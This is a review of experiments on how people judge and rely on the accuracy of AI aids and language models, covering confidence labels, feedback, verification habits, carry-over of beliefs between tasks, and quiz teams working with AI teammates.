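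The rule had information that workers lacked, because the researchers had run each AI up to 50 times on every question to measure its success rate. The 2.6 points may therefore overstate what workers could gain just by trusting GPT-4o more. With Llama, the rule did worse than the workers despite this extra information. The workers could read Llama's response and judge whether its reasoning made sense, which evidently helped them more than the success rates helped the rule.

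### Telling users about an AI's strengths and weaknesses

One way to help users know when an AI errs is to tell them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people, who used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

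One group worked alone and another saw only the AI's answers. A third group also heard at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. For each case, a fourth group saw the AI's confidence in its answer, and a fifth saw its accuracy on similar people. The researchers produced the fifth group's figures by training a second program to sort cases by how often the AI got them wrong.

For four of the AI's eight errors, they also deliberately showed a falsely reassuring confidence or accuracy, above 80%. For the other four, they showed one below 80%, which was a useful warning. The last three columns of the table give the odds that people followed the AI, relative to the odds for people who saw only its answers.

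| Information | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Answers only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "80% accurate" | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

(The group told "80% accurate" saw no figure for individual cases, so its last two entries simply cover the same errors.)

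The true overall figure made people follow the AI somewhat more, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong answers could have been due to chance. The figures for individual cases made people follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones that came with a warning.

Only the two groups with case-by-case figures scored significantly higher than the people who worked alone. This comparison is less secure because the researchers recruited the unaided group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The comparison among the four groups with AI does not have this weakness, and it also suggests that case-by-case figures helped.

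As with the sonar recogniser, knowing the AI's overall accuracy was unlikely to help much, because the AI (80%) was barely more accurate than people working alone (78%). The two most successful groups still scored above 80%, which they could not have done just by knowing the AI's overall accuracy.

Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing participants the AI's accuracy on similar people calibrated their trust slightly better than showing them its confidence. The evidence is thin, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong answers, and the confidence group had the higher average score. The groups also gave similar ratings of how well they understood the AI, even though some made better decisions.

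False reassurance nearly doubled or tripled the odds that people followed a wrong answer. The usefulness of case-by-case figures therefore depends on their accuracy, and the second program in this experiment was right only 66% of the time about whether the AI had erred. The researchers fixed the number of misleading figures at four, and the whole benefit could disappear in a workplace where more of the AI's errors came with high confidence.

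## Since 2022: how people judge the accuracy of language models

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have come to use a large language model as their automated aid. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary prose. Their users often have less evidence of accuracy than people who worked with soldier detectors or classifiers. Usually nobody tells them whether an answer was right. The same model corrects grammar, plans trips and discusses symptoms, and it may be far better at one of these than at another. Developers also replace models within months, so experience with one version can be a poor guide to the next. Users therefore have to judge a model's accuracy largely from how its answers read, what they already know and what they have heard about it.

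### Answers that nobody marks

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

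When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when participants found out about errors.

The experiments made it unusually hard for participants to judge the assistant's accuracy without feedback. In the first four conversations, every version of the assistant agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, always on questions where the participant felt sure. Participants could not use agreement to judge the assistant, because one that was always right agreed with them as often as one that was always wrong. The assistant also had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and participants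 got only about half of the questions right on their own.

Ordinary users can look answers up, but few do so every time. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI systems in May 2025. Only 14 said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. On average, respondents rated the accuracy of the answers they had received at 3.39 out of 5, and 81% recalled at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month.

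Checking only suspicious answers can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, but only five of the errors look odd. A user who checks those five and accepts everything else will estimate its accuracy at 95% when it is 80%. The soldier detector, by contrast, looked worse than it was because its mistakes were often easier to see than its successes.

Jones and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment, who did get feedback, to rate how often the assistant had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. Over all five conversations, the three versions of GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer about 88%, 50% and 10% of the time. Their average ratings were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. If the scale ran evenly from "never" to "always", these ratings would correspond to perceived accuracies of about 67%, 40% and 23%. Participants ranked the three versions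 correctly but saw them as more alike than they were, although a scale with fixed ends pushes ratings closer together to some extent.

The researchers assigned the errors behind those percentages, so the percentages don't measure GPT-4.5's accuracy. OpenAI had also deprecated the model by the time the study appeared in November 2026. It would be better to ask users how likely a model's answers are to be right and then check those answers.

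### Confidence inside the model and confidence on the page

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the perceived and actual accuracy of three models that developers have since replaced. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

A language model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's internal confidence in its answer. For short answers, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". Users don't normally see either of these probabilities.

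In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers used the AUC to measure how well these estimates and the model's internal confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

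| Model | Type of question | Model's accuracy | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, although each model's internal confidence was a useful indicator of which were right. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, readers' stated confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

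Some of the overestimation probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models had low confidence, so the accuracy figures in the table are likely to be lower than the models' scores on the full sets. A participant who knew how GPT-3.5 usually did on such exams would still have overestimated its accuracy here. This doesn't explain the difference in AUC, because the AUCs for readers and models are based on the same questions.

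A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, followed by no reasons, brief reasons or long ones. The median length of GPT-3.5's long explanations was 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones.

More certain wording and longer explanations both raised readers' confidence. But longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons given. Readers may have taken length as a sign of quality, or found something plausible in the extra sentences.

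The researchers then selected from their existing data only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as when the model had low confidence and the text said "not sure". In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording was consistently informative. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

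Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates of its accuracy but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer. They chose the same option as the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2).

This is what one would expect of people who don't know the subject when there are four options. Suppose a model correctly estimates that its answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options then have a 20% chance each on average, so a user with no knowledge of their own should keep the model's answer even though it is probably wrong. Knowing that the answer is doubtful would help if the user could look it up or ask an expert, but the experiment did not give participants another source.

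### Showing users how sure a model is

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Alternatively, once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

Asking a model to state its confidence does not solve the problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%. The models were more overconfident on harder questions, where users would most need a warning.

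This may be one reason *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no benefit from showing people how uncertain a model was about difficult medical questions. People who weren't shown the model's uncertainty got 65.7% of the questions right. Those who were shown it, in one of three forms, got between 61.7% and 64.8% right, and the differences were not significant. In the study by Behzad and colleagues, a confidence figure helped people who were judging incomes, but those people could also draw on their own knowledge.

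Users also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some of whom took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't have to. Confidence labels are meant to guide checking, but they would discourage users who interpret them this way from checking.

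In another experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on how people judged the chatbot, but these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This would make sense if labels matter mainly as a substitute for feedback. Each person saw only one answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use the labels over weeks.

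### Failures on simple diagrams

People who see a model's errors may learn more from some than from others. With older aids, errors on easy cases reduced trust and reliance the most. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested whether this also holds for generative AI, using a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

The 577 participants first watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures came either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price and got to use the tool. This gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

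More errors reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid only one or two cents less than those who had seen it fail on complex ones, and the difference was not significant. The experiment had enough participants to reliably detect only differences of about five cents or more, so it does not rule out a smaller one.

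This result differs from what Madhavan and colleagues found with target detection, perhaps because participants in this study saw the outcome of every attempt and then a summary of the errors. They did not have to notice mistakes themselves, so mistakes on simple diagrams were no easier to spot. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's opinion of how useful AI is more than errors on complex ones, so they may still have affected beliefs, but not enough to make a clear difference to what people would pay.

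Bids also changed much less than the tool's record did. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would lower their bid by 20 cents, from 45 cents for a 90% chance of winning 50 cents to 25 cents for a 50% chance. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

### One belief for several tasks

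People often judge a person's ability at one task from their performance at another. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is finicky about correcting grammar, whom we might also expect to be good at constructing sentences. The article describes research in which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan argued that people generalise about language models in the same way. This is riskier with a model because its abilities may not be related in the way a person's are.

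In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how far people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to another. They told 240 people that one AI would help with three tasks, but scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round they either let the AI answer or answered themselves, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

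People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If one person's final estimate for a task was ten points higher than another's, their first estimate for the next task was three or four points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions at 85% would therefore begin the grammar task 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished trip planning at 35%.

This correlation could arise without any carry-over if optimistic people gave high estimates for every task. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's first estimates on the next, as long as the analysis left out what they had come to believe. Optimism cannot explain that, because the researchers varied the order of the tasks. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. An AI that does badly at one language task may well do badly at another, so a user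 who knows nothing else about it has some reason to lower their expectations.

Participants corrected these expectations slowly with experience. Before each task, they said how they would change their estimate if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The researchers used these responses to calculate how much each result should have changed the estimate under Bayes' rule. The actual changes were about half as large. Ten rounds may therefore be too few to undo a misleading start, even with immediate feedback, which chatbot users seldom get.

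People's beliefs also predicted whether they handed the next question to the AI. With other factors held constant, the odds of handing it over were about 21% higher when belief in the AI was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when self-confidence was ten points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI matters more than self-confidence, but the margins of error are too large to be sure that one effect is stronger.

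Stated estimates had predicted behaviour less well in the ship-classification experiments. One likely reason is that people in those experiments saw the aid's advice before accepting or rejecting it, while these participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer. They could not judge the answer, so their general belief about the AI had more influence.

### Better models and better descriptions

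When a new model replaces an old one, users may know little about it except its name and advertised abilities. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied the name and advertised abilities separately from the model itself. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4). An introductory page described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Participants then worked with their assigned model to reproduce an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

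Before they began, people who expected a stronger model than the one they would use rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. Using the model only narrowed this gap. Expectations also changed how people worked on the acronyms. Those who expected a weaker model collaborated with it more, while those who expected a stronger one mostly gave it orders and stayed closer to its wording.

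Each step up in the model's real rank raised the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the rank shown on the page, relative to the real rank, raised it by 0.14, which could easily be due to chance. This is one of the few experiments to vary a model's capability and people's beliefs about it independently and score the joint result, and the estimated effect of capability was larger.

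But participants' beliefs about the model had little chance to affect the results, because everyone had to spend at least five minutes with it on each task, even if they thought it was weak. Morabito and colleagues make a similar point: a model contributes to a shared draft whatever its user thinks of it, whereas someone taking advice can reject it. The study was also too small to exclude a moderate effect of belief. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human judges, who agreed no better with one another.

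Trust has a more direct effect when people choose whether to accept an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People more familiar with chatbots were also less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

### Quiz teams with AI teammates

Experienced people working with several models did much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. The systems, which used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, answered 30% to 80% of the tournament questions correctly. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

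The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers were right 59.4% of the time. The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by picking the correct AI answer whenever there was one.

Gor and colleagues found that players over-relied on an AI in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first, and under-relied in 3.9% of the cases where they were wrong and an AI was right. These rates are low partly because many of the choices were easy, since a player with no answer loses nothing by taking an AI's. In about half of all cases, players had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

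Players did much worse when one of the two AIs repeated their mistake, with under-reliance rising to 64.5%. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, players abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

When players revised an answer, they most often cited agreement between the AIs (54.8% of cases) or their own knowledge (35.0%). They seldom cited an AI's confidence figure, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the systems, so 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

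Players favoured explanations that quoted the question or resembled its wording, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. However, a language model had scored the explanations for coherence and understanding. If it could tell which answers were right, that may have influenced its scores, and players could not have relied on the same knowledge. Of the leading features, only citing specific evidence from the question both attracted players and predicted a correct answer.

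Unlike most chatbot users, the players could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail. They chose two AI systems for each game. At the start of the tournaments they knew nothing about the systems, whose nicknames hid the underlying models, but they generally came to prefer the ones that performed better. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, players picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. Each round had its own theme, so changes in the questions may account for some of that improvement.
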